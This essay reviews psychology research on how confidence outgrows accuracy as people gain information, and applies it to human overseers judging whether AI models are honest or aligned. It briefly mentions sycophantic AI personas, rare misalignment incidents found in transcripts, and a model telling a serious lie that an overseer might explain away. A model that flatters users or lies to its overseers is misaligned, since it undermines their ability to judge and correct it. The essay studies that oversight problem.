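# Why longer conversations with a chatbot may raise overseers' confidence without improving their judgment

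## What does it mean for confidence to grow faster than accuracy?

Companies run automated tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before releasing them. People also judge a model by talking with it or by reading what it wrote to somebody else. An overseer is someone whose judgment of a system's answers, actions or character affects how developers train it, whether they release it or how others use it. Psychologists have studied how extra information affects human judgment since at least the 1960s, and they have often found that people's confidence grows faster than their accuracy. Whether the same happens to overseers who spend longer with a chatbot is a newer question, and the direct evidence is limited.

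Suppose an overseer talks with a new model for ten minutes and decides that it is honest. She continues for three hours and still thinks so. If she did this with many models, the extra time might make her verdicts more accurate, or it might only make her more certain of them. She would have trouble telling which had happened, because she would feel surer either way.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave its model Claude Mythos 20 hours of psychiatry, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Nobody can tell from the length of the sessions whether the conclusions were better than they would have been after two hours.

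### Scoring a set of verdicts

Accuracy is the share of a person's judgments that are right or, when she predicts quantities, the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes. Confidence is the probability she gives to being right. Calibration is how well the two match. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the judgments in which she has 80% confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

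Suppose the overseer checks 20 of a chatbot's answers, is 80% confident in each verdict, and gets 13 verdicts right. Her accuracy is 65%, so she is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Whether confidence exceeds accuracy can be judged only over a series of verdicts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) point out in *Calibration of probabilities* that someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 has not necessarily made an error if it proves false, but something is wrong if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true. Even over 20 verdicts, a perfectly calibrated judge who was 80% confident in each would have about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer right.

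Overconfidence also leaves out how much the overseer knows. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, covers both. For each judgment, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judgment was right, 0 if it was wrong), square it, and average over all the judgments. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the overseer:

- 13 right verdicts: 13 × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.52
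- 7 wrong verdicts: 7 × (0.8 − 0)² = 4.48
- Brier score: (0.52 + 4.48) / 20 = 0.25

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time, so they also score 0.5², or 0.25. The overseer does know something, but she scores no better. If she had said 65% each time, she would have scored 0.2275.

If a judge states the same confidence c every time and has accuracy a, her Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The first term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. In the example, where accuracy is 65% and confidence is 80%, the terms are 0.2275 and 0.0225. If the overseer said 65% after ten minutes and 80% after three hours, without changing any verdicts, the long conversation worsened her score from 0.2275 to 0.25.

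Besides good calibration, an overseer also needs resolution, which is the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that will not. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning in a city where half the days are wet. The forecaster has perfect calibration but no resolution. An overseer who said 65% about everything would have the same defect, because she could not tell anyone which seven verdicts to check again.

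### Flat, lagging and falling accuracy

Confidence grows faster than accuracy if, as confidence rises, accuracy rises by less, stays flat, or falls.

| | Average confidence | Right out of 20 | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | 65% | 13 | 0 points | 0.2275 |
| After three hours, accuracy flat | 80% | 13 | 15 points | 0.25 |
| After three hours, accuracy lagging | 85% | 15 | 10 points | 0.1975 |
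| After three hours, accuracy falling | 80% | 11 | 25 points | 0.31 |

If accuracy rises more slowly than confidence, the overseer ends up more overconfident than she was at ten minutes, but also a better judge by her Brier score. The long conversation was worth having, though anyone who relies on her verdicts should discount her certainty. If accuracy stays flat, the extra hours didn't help, and if it falls, she should have stopped early.

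To tell the patterns apart, researchers need to measure confidence and accuracy on the same kind of judgment at two or more amounts of contact with the chatbot. They also need further evidence, which differs for each pattern.

To show that accuracy stayed flat, a study needs enough judgments to rule out a gain large enough to matter. The best-known candidate for confidence rising while accuracy stays flat is Oskamp's 1965 experiment, in which clinicians read more and more of one patient's case history. In a recent candidate, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to infer the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer, either in words or as a heat map. After they saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose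 from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81, while accuracy went to 48.8%.

That sample is small, and the pattern did not carry over to another task. When Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, those who saw the AI system's answer with its explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. The AI model was also newer, so the change of task may not fully explain the different result. Extra material from a chatbot can improve judgment in some settings.

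It is harder to show that accuracy improved less than confidence, because the two must be measured on a common scale. A rise of 0.2 on a five-point confidence scale can't be compared directly with a rise in percentage points of accuracy. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) report three studies in which judges' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they received more information. They suggest that people do not allow for their own limited ability to use the additional information.

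The natural way to test whether extra information lowers accuracy is to withhold it from a comparison group. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score, and also told half of them the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, but it made participants less accurate because they gave less weight to the statistics. When real money was at stake, fans who knew the names earned less than fans who didn't.

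Confidence does not always grow faster than accuracy. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people over three years and found that confidence and accuracy rose together. Average confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month to 76.4% in the last, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. The mix of questions changed over that time, but confidence and accuracy also rose together within questions as the closing date approached, with a small, steady gap between them. The forecasters had the advantages of stating probabilities for every outcome, knowing that the researchers would score them, and seeing their performance on leaderboards. Even so, they were right only 84% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain. On average, they also overestimated how often they would be right, even though they rated their own expertise below that of their fellow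 forecasters.

Such feedback may matter a good deal with chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant's record of being helpful or unhelpful affected its persuasiveness only when participants got feedback on outcomes.

Many studies of chatbots measure confidence, but confidence alone is not enough to tell the three patterns apart from one another or from ordinary learning. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held discussions with AI personas that differed in sycophancy, or how much they flattered and agreed with the user. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. This rise could have occurred whether participants' opinions got better, got worse or stayed the same.

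Some evidence suggests that longer conversations can improve accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who used a chatbot to look for information were more accurate when they interacted with it for longer than they usually did. Their stated confidence did not significantly predict whether they were right. But the participants chose how long to continue, and they may have continued longer when doing so was most likely to help. A decisive experiment would randomly assign overseers to short or long conversations with a model, then measure both their confidence and their accuracy in judging its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. No such experiment appears to exist, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

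### Talking with a system and reading its transcripts

An overseer can hold the conversation herself or read the transcript, which is the written record of a conversation with a model or of the steps an AI agent took. She can follow up on a strange reply only if she is in the conversation, because a reader has to rely on the questions someone else asked.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared interrogators in Turing tests, who question an unseen party and decide whether it is a human or a machine, with students who read the transcripts. The 109 students each judged 50 of 500 transcripts. They were right 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, while the original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. The students were less accurate on longer transcripts, but the interrogators' accuracy did not vary significantly with length.

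Rathi and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for both findings. The interrogators came from social media and the readers from a university's psychology department, so the two groups may have differed in skill. Interrogators could also stop early once they felt sure, so the short transcripts may be the ones that contain a giveaway.

### Answers, work and disposition

Rathi and colleagues could score their judges because they knew which parties were human. How fully anyone can score an overseer depends on whether she is judging the correctness of an answer, the soundness of a piece of work, or a system's disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations, including those she has not seen.

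It is easier to score people's judgments of answers to questions than their judgments of a piece of work, such as a computer program or a research report. An LSAT question has an answer key, so a researcher can collect hundreds of judgments in an afternoon and compute every quantity defined above. For a program or report, tests catch some faults, paid expert reviewers catch others, and a few appear only after months of use. Without a single key, researchers can score these judgments only late and incompletely.

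A disposition is much harder to judge, in part because the overseer sees behaviour in a sample of situations and draws a conclusion about the rest. Zare (2026) observes in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that different internal organisation can produce the same output, and she argues that evidence of alignment must show a system's values holding steady when conditions and incentives change. Examining the internals directly does not yet solve the problem. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), practically all useful safety assessments are still behavioural. Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tested several Claude models, letting copies of each model talk to each other in 200 conversations. The models differed consistently in their favourite topics and emoji, but the company could not say whether these were personalities in any meaningful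 sense or only trained habits of style.

Twenty verdicts on unrelated answers give an overseer twenty chances to be right, but twenty verdicts on one model's honesty are closer to a single chance, because one mistake about the model's disposition would make most of them wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a person who gets no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated over a set of interchangeable events only if she regards the events as independent.

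The behaviour that worries overseers most may also be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents of this kind. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 10,000. An overseer who puts the chance at zero on every task gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who states the true rate gets 0.00009999. The scores are practically the same, although the first overseer has missed the danger altogether.

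Researchers can make some progress by narrowing the question to specific tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces tests for four, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and differences in these tendencies predicted how well otherwise similar systems performed. Others could in principle check an overseer's forecasts about such tendencies, although risk aversion is very different from honesty under pressure.

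Release decisions depend on the broad verdicts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for the evaluation group METR whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. They worked only from the company's internal report, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. There will never be an answer key to check that judgment against. A year without catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

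## What happens when experts are given more information about a case?

For a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp recruited 32 judges: eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and six undergraduates. They all read about the same 29-year-old man, Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. Plous describes the instalments in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. The first described Kidd as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant in a floral decorating studio. The second covered his childhood up to age 12, the third his high school and college years, and the fourth his army service and the years after it.

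After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd. Every question had five options, and the judges estimated how likely each of their answers was to be right, from 20% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Oskamp drew the questions from the facts of the case, but the judges had to answer them from their general impression of Kidd's personality.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
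|---|---|---|---|
| After instalment 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| After instalment 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| After instalment 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| After instalment 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Someone guessing at random would get five of the 25 questions right. The judges averaged six and a half after the first instalment and about seven after the last. By then, their stated confidence implied that they expected to get 13, and more than 90% of them were overconfident. They also changed fewer answers at each new stage, so much of the later reading only made them surer of answers they had already given.

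Oskamp found no significant differences between the psychologists, the graduate students and the undergraduates. With only eight psychologists and six undergraduates, he could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the professionals, though probably not a large one.

The experiment has other limits. All 25 questions concerned one man, and if Kidd was unusual, his story would have misled every judge in the same way. Accuracy also stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing, which may mean that the case study contained very little that helped answer these questions. If so, Oskamp showed that people grow more confident as they read material they can't use, but did not test what happens when the material is useful.

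He had also deliberately made some of the wrong options tempting. A reader with a vivid picture of Kidd might be drawn to one because it fit that picture. This probably made the judges look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary test. It explains the growth in their confidence less well, because the options were the same at every stage.

Some later accounts make Oskamp's experiment sound closer to medical practice than it was. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, for example, describes clinicians diagnosing a patient as they received more history and test results. Oskamp's judges answered multiple-choice questions about a life story, so their 28% accuracy does not show how often clinicians diagnose patients correctly.

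### Race handicappers and football fans

Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers, described a test of eight handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. He had chosen them for their skill. From a list of 88 facts about a horse's record, each handicapper picked the five he would most want if limited to five, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Each handicapper then predicted the same races with each set in turn.

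Each race had ten horses, so a random guess would pick the winner 10% of the time. According to the Jason Collins blog's *Additional information*, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, whether they had five facts or 40. Their confidence was 19% with five facts, close to their accuracy, but it rose to 24% with ten facts and above 30% with all 40.

In a talk quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic warned that the flat average was "somewhat misleading". With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Eight people are too few to show whether the individual differences were real or due to luck, and Slovic was still running the study when he gave the talk.

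Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. They often ranked the horses differently, and their rankings changed more when they had more facts. This was true whether he counted changes in the predicted winner, changes anywhere in the top five, or the total distance the horses had moved in the rankings. So the handicappers became less consistent as they became more confident. Consistency is useful because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Someone could give an overseer the same transcript twice, some weeks apart, and see whether she reached the same verdict.

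Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, later cited Slovic's study of handicappers in a book for intelligence analysts. He argued that a few dominant factors determine most of an analyst's judgment, and that analysts use much less of their information than they think. The comparison is reasonable, but it applies a result from eight people to a different profession. Slovic expected his findings to hold wherever skilled people combine large amounts of quantitative information by judgment, but a conversation with a chatbot is mostly not quantitative.

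The order of the information matters too. Each handicapper first received the facts he considered most useful, so he thought the sixth to the fortieth were less useful. Many of these probably also largely repeated earlier facts. For example, a horse's percentage of wins adds nothing for someone who knows how many races it has run and won. It would therefore be understandable for accuracy to level off after five facts, but the handicappers were wrong to become more confident because of the other 35.

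In the football study by Tsai and colleagues, more information did help a little. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes the design of one of their three experiments. People who knew a lot about American college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They first saw six statistics on each team's season so far, such as average yards gained per game, then predicted the winner and the points margin and gave their confidence. They then saw six more statistics and answered again, repeating this until they had seen 30.

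When the fans had 30 statistics instead of six, their accuracy rose from about 63% to 67% and their confidence from about 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12. The Health Care Blog treats accuracy as unchanged, but a four-point gain would be worth having if it was real. Whether the fans became better judges overall depends on how one weighs accuracy against calibration. If every fan had stated the average confidence for every game, the Brier score would have been 0.2356 with six statistics and 0.2355 with 30, because the extra certainty would have almost exactly cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

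Extra information can also lead people to neglect better information. Hall and colleagues found that people predicted basketball games less accurately when they knew the teams' names, partly because they bet on familiar teams against the statistical odds. The names may be useful to fans who know about the teams' players and form, but the win records and halftime scores were better predictors.

Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, reversed the order, giving people the names first and the scores afterwards. They asked 50 Turkish students, most of whom knew almost nothing about English football, to predict the 32 matches in one round of the FA Cup. When students had heard of only one of the two teams or its city, they picked that team 95% of the time. This worked well, and the Turkish students got 62.5% of their predictions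 right, compared with 65.6% for British students recruited for their interest in football.

The Turkish students then learned the half-time scores for 19 of the matches and predicted those again. Their accuracy was 60.0%, not significantly different from before, while their average confidence rose from 67.2% to 69.5%. The 19 matches may have been harder than the full 32, so the comparison is rough. A half-time score should help a lot, but the students made limited use of it. In the 42 cases where an unfamiliar team led a familiar one at half-time, they stayed with the familiar team 25 times.

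### Practice with the right answers

In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) tried to show that study makes people overconfident, but mostly failed. They ran eight experiments for the US Department of Defense. In the typical experiment, participants studied examples for a few minutes, then judged new ones and gave a probability for each judgment. Some participants saw every example labeled with the right answer, while others saw the examples without labels.

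Fischhoff and Slovic chose tasks that they thought nobody could learn in the time available, so that studying labelled examples would give people only a false sense of skill. Participants had to tell European handwriting from American, malignant ulcers from benign ones using seven signs, or European children's drawings from Asian ones. In another task, they were given the first three finishers in a horse race and had to pick the winner. To the researchers' "surprise (and chagrin)", people learned two of the tasks. The table compares those who studied labelled examples with those who went straight to the test.

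| Task | Accuracy from guessing | No examples: accuracy / confidence | Labelled examples: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 50% | 56.8% / 64.1% | 77.0% / 74.5% |
| Ulcers | 50% | 50.0% / 64.3% | 76.3% / 70.2% |
| Horse races | 33% | 40.0% / 62.1% | 41.5% / 60.3% |
| Children's drawings | 50% | 51.1% / 65.0% | 57.7% / 63.1% |

In the handwriting and ulcer tasks, accuracy rose much more than confidence, and people who would otherwise have been overconfident became slightly underconfident. Accuracy reached 70.5% with just one pair of labelled ulcers. In the horse-racing task, where people learned almost nothing, confidence stayed about the same. Fischhoff and Slovic recruited the groups in the two columns at different times, so small differences between them mean little, but the gains in the handwriting and ulcer tasks are too large for that to matter.

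People who had studied no examples were still overconfident. They were between 62% and 65% confident in all four tasks, however well they did. Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that people feel some competence as soon as they understand what a task requires. In the task with children's drawings, Fischhoff and Slovic told participants that it might well be impossible and that they could answer 50% every time. Only 6 of 76 gave that answer throughout, and average confidence was about five points lower than without the warning.

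These participants were learning about a kind of case from examples whose answers they knew. Oskamp's judges were reading more about one man, and they never learned the right answers to the questions about him. An overseer could be in either position. If she studies transcripts from models whose faults other people have already established, she may learn what the faults look like, as people did with the ulcers. If she spends a fourth hour with a model nobody understands yet, her position is closer to that of Oskamp's judges when they read about Kidd's army years.

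### When growing confidence improves calibration

Rising confidence can be harmless even after accuracy stops improving, if people were underconfident to begin with. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) showed people a screen of scattered objects, such as balls of four colours, for four seconds at a time. Participants said which type was the most common and how confident they were. They also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. The researchers randomly assigned 220 people to see each screen two, five or eight times.

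| Times seen | Right about the commonest type | Confidence | Ranges that contained the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | 36.8% |

Between five viewings and eight, accuracy was flat and confidence rose by more than six points, much as in Oskamp's experiment. But people who had seen the screen five times were underconfident by eight points, and those who had seen it eight times by only one, so the extra confidence matched their accuracy better. Plous notes that earlier research found overconfidence to be greatest where people do little better than chance and smallest at about 80% accuracy, above which people often become underconfident. Oskamp's questions were at the hard end of that range, and this task was much nearer the easy end.

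In another of their experiments, Haran and colleagues let 183 people look as often as they liked. Those who looked more were more accurate (a correlation of 0.42) and better calibrated. They may have differed in other ways, since they also scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to search for and weigh evidence against one's own view. That trait did not predict accuracy when the researchers fixed the number of viewings. This suggests that open-minded people did better in the experiment with unlimited viewings because they looked more often, not because they made better use of what they saw.

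Every extra look at the screen was as reliable as the last, which is seldom true outside a laboratory. So Haran and colleagues also had 200 people predict ten American football games from a past season, and let them ask for up to ten facts about each. In the six games won by the team with the better record, people who had asked for more facts predicted more accurately (a correlation of 0.31). In the other four, the weaker team won, and people who had asked for more facts did worse (−0.50) because they relied on evidence that favored the losing team. Overall, participants got 56.5% right with an average confidence of 70.6%.

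Together with the handwriting and ulcer tasks, these results suggest that the amount of information matters less than whether it is diagnostic, meaning more likely to appear if one answer is true than if another is. People also have to be able to use it. The half-time scores were diagnostic, but the Turkish students made little use of them.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a range

Studies disagree partly because researchers asked different questions. Oskamp and Slovic asked people how sure they were of a particular answer. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people to predict numbers and to give a range for each, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. The ranges were too narrow, as such ranges usually are. But when people had more information, they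 gave wider ranges and made better predictions, so their overconfidence fell.

Two years later, the same researchers tried to explain the contrast. In the four experiments reported in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information* (Peterson and Pitz, 1988), more information made people more confident that their prediction was right but also less certain about which values were possible. This makes little statistical sense, because someone who becomes surer of a number should rule out more of the alternatives. Peterson and Pitz suggest that people use information in two ways. When they think about the possible outcomes, each new fact brings another outcome to mind. When they already have a prediction, they use the facts to evaluate it, influenced by their beliefs about what makes predictions accurate.

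Suppose an overseer has to predict how many of 100 dangerous requests a model will refuse. After one short conversation, she might predict 95, with a range of 90 to 100. After a long conversation in which the model surprised her twice, she might still predict 95 and feel more confident in that number, but widen her range to 75 to 100. If her employer asked only how confident she was in her prediction, it would not learn that she now thought a much worse result was possible.

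Asking for ranges does not eliminate overconfidence, though. In the experiment with the scattered objects, the 80% ranges contained the true number only about 40% of the time, and more viewings made them neither wider nor more accurate. Whether judges are overconfident also depends on the question they are answering. The same participants were underconfident about which type of object was the most common. The British football fans were overconfident about individual predictions, with an average confidence of 70.1% when 65.6% were correct, but when Ayton and colleagues asked how many of the 32 predictions they had got right, the typical answer was 56.3%.

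### Repeated judgments and feedback

Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues all asked the same people about the same cases repeatedly. In their 1988 experiments, Peterson and Pitz found that information raised confidence more when each person received several amounts of it than when separate groups received different amounts. People who see information being added to a case may feel they should be more confident than before. This might help explain why Slovic's handicappers gained confidence from extra facts while Fischhoff and Slovic's participants gained none from extra races, though the two studies also differed in what they added and in the participants' expertise.

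The effect does not depend on repetition. Haran and colleagues' participants each experienced only one number of viewings, yet average confidence was 14 points higher in the group with eight than in the group with two. But an overseer in a long conversation knows how long it has lasted and is usually revisiting a verdict she has already formed, so she resembles Oskamp's judges more than Haran's participants.

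Doctors' confidence sometimes becomes a better guide to their accuracy as they learn more about a case. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched video cases in three stages, and some of the simulated patients had more than one disease. As the physicians saw more, they generally became more confident in correct diagnoses and less confident in wrong ones. They had seen all the symptoms by the last stage, so the later videos gave them evidence that could rule out a suspected diagnosis, while Kidd's biography may not have contained comparable evidence.

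Feedback can help too, if the cases are not too hard. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns correctly diagnosed 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. On easy cases, their confidence explained 6% of the variation in accuracy without feedback and 22% with feedback that included information about the cases. On difficult cases, it explained 1% with or without such feedback. Plous lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters among people with little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. Overseers who judge a model's honesty have hard cases and seldom find out whether they were right.

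Direct repeats of Oskamp's experiment are hard to find, so the evidence for a general pattern comes from studies of other tasks, and their results are mixed. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance*, people became more confident as they put in more effort and gained experience, but their accuracy only sometimes improved. The amount of relevant information available to them had a small effect on their confidence, although the study had little statistical power to detect a larger one.

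*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians judged mental health or psychological questions and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was small, at 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. If clinicians got half their judgments right overall, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that they were right in 57.5% of the more confident half of their judgments and 42.5% of the less confident half.

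Miller and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy than scholars had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative correlations, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But people can be very overconfident even when their confidence correlates with their accuracy. Plous gives the example of someone who is right 50% of the time when 70% confident, 60% when 80% confident and 70% when 90% confident. That person's confidence correlates perfectly with accuracy but is always 20 points too high.

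The correlation also doesn't show what happens as a clinician learns more about one patient, which was Oskamp's question. The meta-analysis comes closest to addressing it by comparing types of study. The link between confidence and accuracy was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, and stronger when they worked from written materials.

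## Does talking with a person teach more than reading about them?

Oskamp's judges could only read about Joseph Kidd, but an overseer who talks with a chatbot can choose her own questions, so she might learn more in an hour than a reader would. Psychologists have mostly studied this with interviews, in which one person questions another and then predicts how that person will perform.

Interviews have a poor record. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, describe a case from 1979, when a new law made the University of Texas's medical school in Houston accept 50 extra applicants late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asks whatever seems useful. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, the 50 extra students did not differ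 meaningfully from those the school had initially chosen in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours.

The Houston interviews seem to have added little, but they might have been harmless. Dana and colleagues tested whether an interview can make predictions worse, and whether interviewers notice when the answers they get are meaningless.

### Interviews with random answers

In the first of their three studies, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes to predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester. They knew the student's age, major, year and courses. After the interview they also learned the student's GPA from earlier semesters, which the experimenters told them was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most of them then predicted a second student's GPA from the same kind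 of background information, without an interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual GPA |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPA alone | 0.65 |
| Participants' predictions without an interview | 0.61 |
| Participants' predictions after an interview | 0.31 |

The interviewers would have done much better if they had ignored the conversation and written down the earlier GPA.

Dana and colleagues also varied the interviews. One group of 25 could ask anything. Another 25 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as "yes" or "no", and the interviewees answered truthfully. The remaining 26 had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers.

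The interviewee noted the first letters of the last two words in each question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes, and otherwise it was no. "Do you like morning classes?" gives M and C, both in the first half, so the answer was yes. "Do you study at night?" gives A and N, so the answer was no. The rule kept the mix of yes and no answers fairly even. If 70% of the words began with letters from the first half of the alphabet, the answer would be yes 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

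Some of the interviewees worried that these conversations would break down and reveal the secret, but none did. Afterwards the interviewers rated two statements from 1 (disagree) to 4 (agree).

| | Any question, truthful | Two-option questions, truthful | Two-option questions, random after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am able to infer a lot about this person" | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| The interview gave me valuable information for predicting GPA | 3.12 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
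| Correlation of predictions with actual GPA | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so there is no reason to think random answers helped. But the interviewers who got them felt they had learned just as much.

The study was small, with only seven GPAs to predict. The interviewees in the random group had also told the truth for the first ten minutes, which may have been long enough to form an impression. The ratings measured how much insight raters felt they had, not how likely they thought they were to be right, so they can't be used to calculate overconfidence.

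### Sensemaking and dilution

Dana and colleagues attribute the interviewers' satisfaction to sensemaking, which means fitting whatever one hears, even noise, into a coherent story. If an answer doesn't fit the interviewer's impression, she can adjust the impression or ask more questions until the answers fit again.

They give the example of a woman who thought she was five minutes early for a job interview. Someone had told her the wrong time, and the panel believed she was 25 minutes late. Nobody asked about the delay. She got the job, and one interviewer later remarked on how composed she had been. The panel could just as easily have decided that she was arrogant, and a single question would have shown that both interpretations were wrong.

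Choosing the questions is less of an advantage than it seems. It helps an interviewer who asks questions that could prove her wrong, but people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

Sensemaking explains why the interviewers felt well informed, but not why their predictions got worse. Dana and colleagues point to dilution as the cause. Dilution occurs when uninformative detail weakens the influence of good evidence on a judgment. The interviewers had one excellent clue, the earlier GPA, and many casual observations of unknown value. They could have ignored the observations, but people find that hard to do.

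A rough calculation supports this explanation. Across the three groups, the interviewers' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.58 with earlier GPA, which itself had a correlation of 0.65 with the students' actual grades. If everything else in the predictions was unrelated to those grades, the predictions should have correlated with them at about 0.58 × 0.65, or 0.38. The actual correlation was 0.31, so whatever else the interviewers relied on seems not to have made their predictions more accurate.

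Dilution did not appear in the second study, in which 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of holding one. Each of eight new interviewees had recorded one truthful interview and one with random answers throughout. The viewers' predictions correlated with actual GPA at 0.28 after an interview and 0.26 without one. But earlier GPA was a much weaker predictor for these interviewees (0.37), so there was less good evidence to dilute. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model is more likely to hurt an overseer's judgment if she already has good test results for that model and lets the chat outweigh them.

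Viewers of random interviews still seemed to make sense of what they saw. When asked whether they could infer a lot about the person, they gave the same average rating as viewers of truthful interviews, 3.47 out of 5. Dana and colleagues then told both groups that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a truthful interview, 29 got it right. Of the 32 who had watched a random one, 19 thought it was truthful. The viewers did better than chance overall, so they could partly detect random answers once they knew to look for them.

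In the third study, 169 students read a description of the first experiment, modified so that the random answers lasted for the whole interview. They ranked the types of interview, and having no interview, by how much each would help them predict accurately. More than half ranked having no interview last, and 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (2016), by Edgar Kausel and his collaborators, reports that people responsible for hiring were more overconfident when they had information from unstructured interviews than when they had only test scores. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better worker. All of them saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, but those who also saw interview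 scores picked the better worker less often. Other people had conducted the interviews, so interview results can impair the judgment even of someone who never met the candidate.

Interviews can still reasonably be defended on the grounds that they might reveal a rare fact that outweighs everything else. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such a fact a "broken leg", because even someone who often goes to the cinema will probably stay at home tonight if they have just broken a leg. Meehl replied that if people were good at spotting such facts, they would predict better than statistical formulas, which they seldom do. Dana and colleagues point out that Meehl was treating all errors as equally serious. If an employer mainly wants to avoid one disastrous hire, an interview that exposes that candidate could be worth a few more mistakes about ordinary ones. Overseers are often in a similar position,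 since one serious lie by a model may matter more than hundreds of good answers. But someone who can make sense of random answers may also find an innocent explanation for the lie.

### Roommates and dating partners

Twenty minutes is a short time to get to know somebody. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) studied people who had known each other for weeks or years.

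Swann and Gill began with dating couples who had been together for between three weeks and six years. One partner filled in questionnaires about self-esteem, abilities, favourite activities and sexual history. The other predicted the answers and gave a confidence for each prediction or group of predictions. Average confidence was around 80% on all four questionnaires, but people predicted only 29% of their partner's answers about activities exactly, and 44% of those about self-esteem, compared with 14% and 20% expected by chance. People guessed that they had matched about 22 of the 37 answers about activities exactly, but the true average was about 11.

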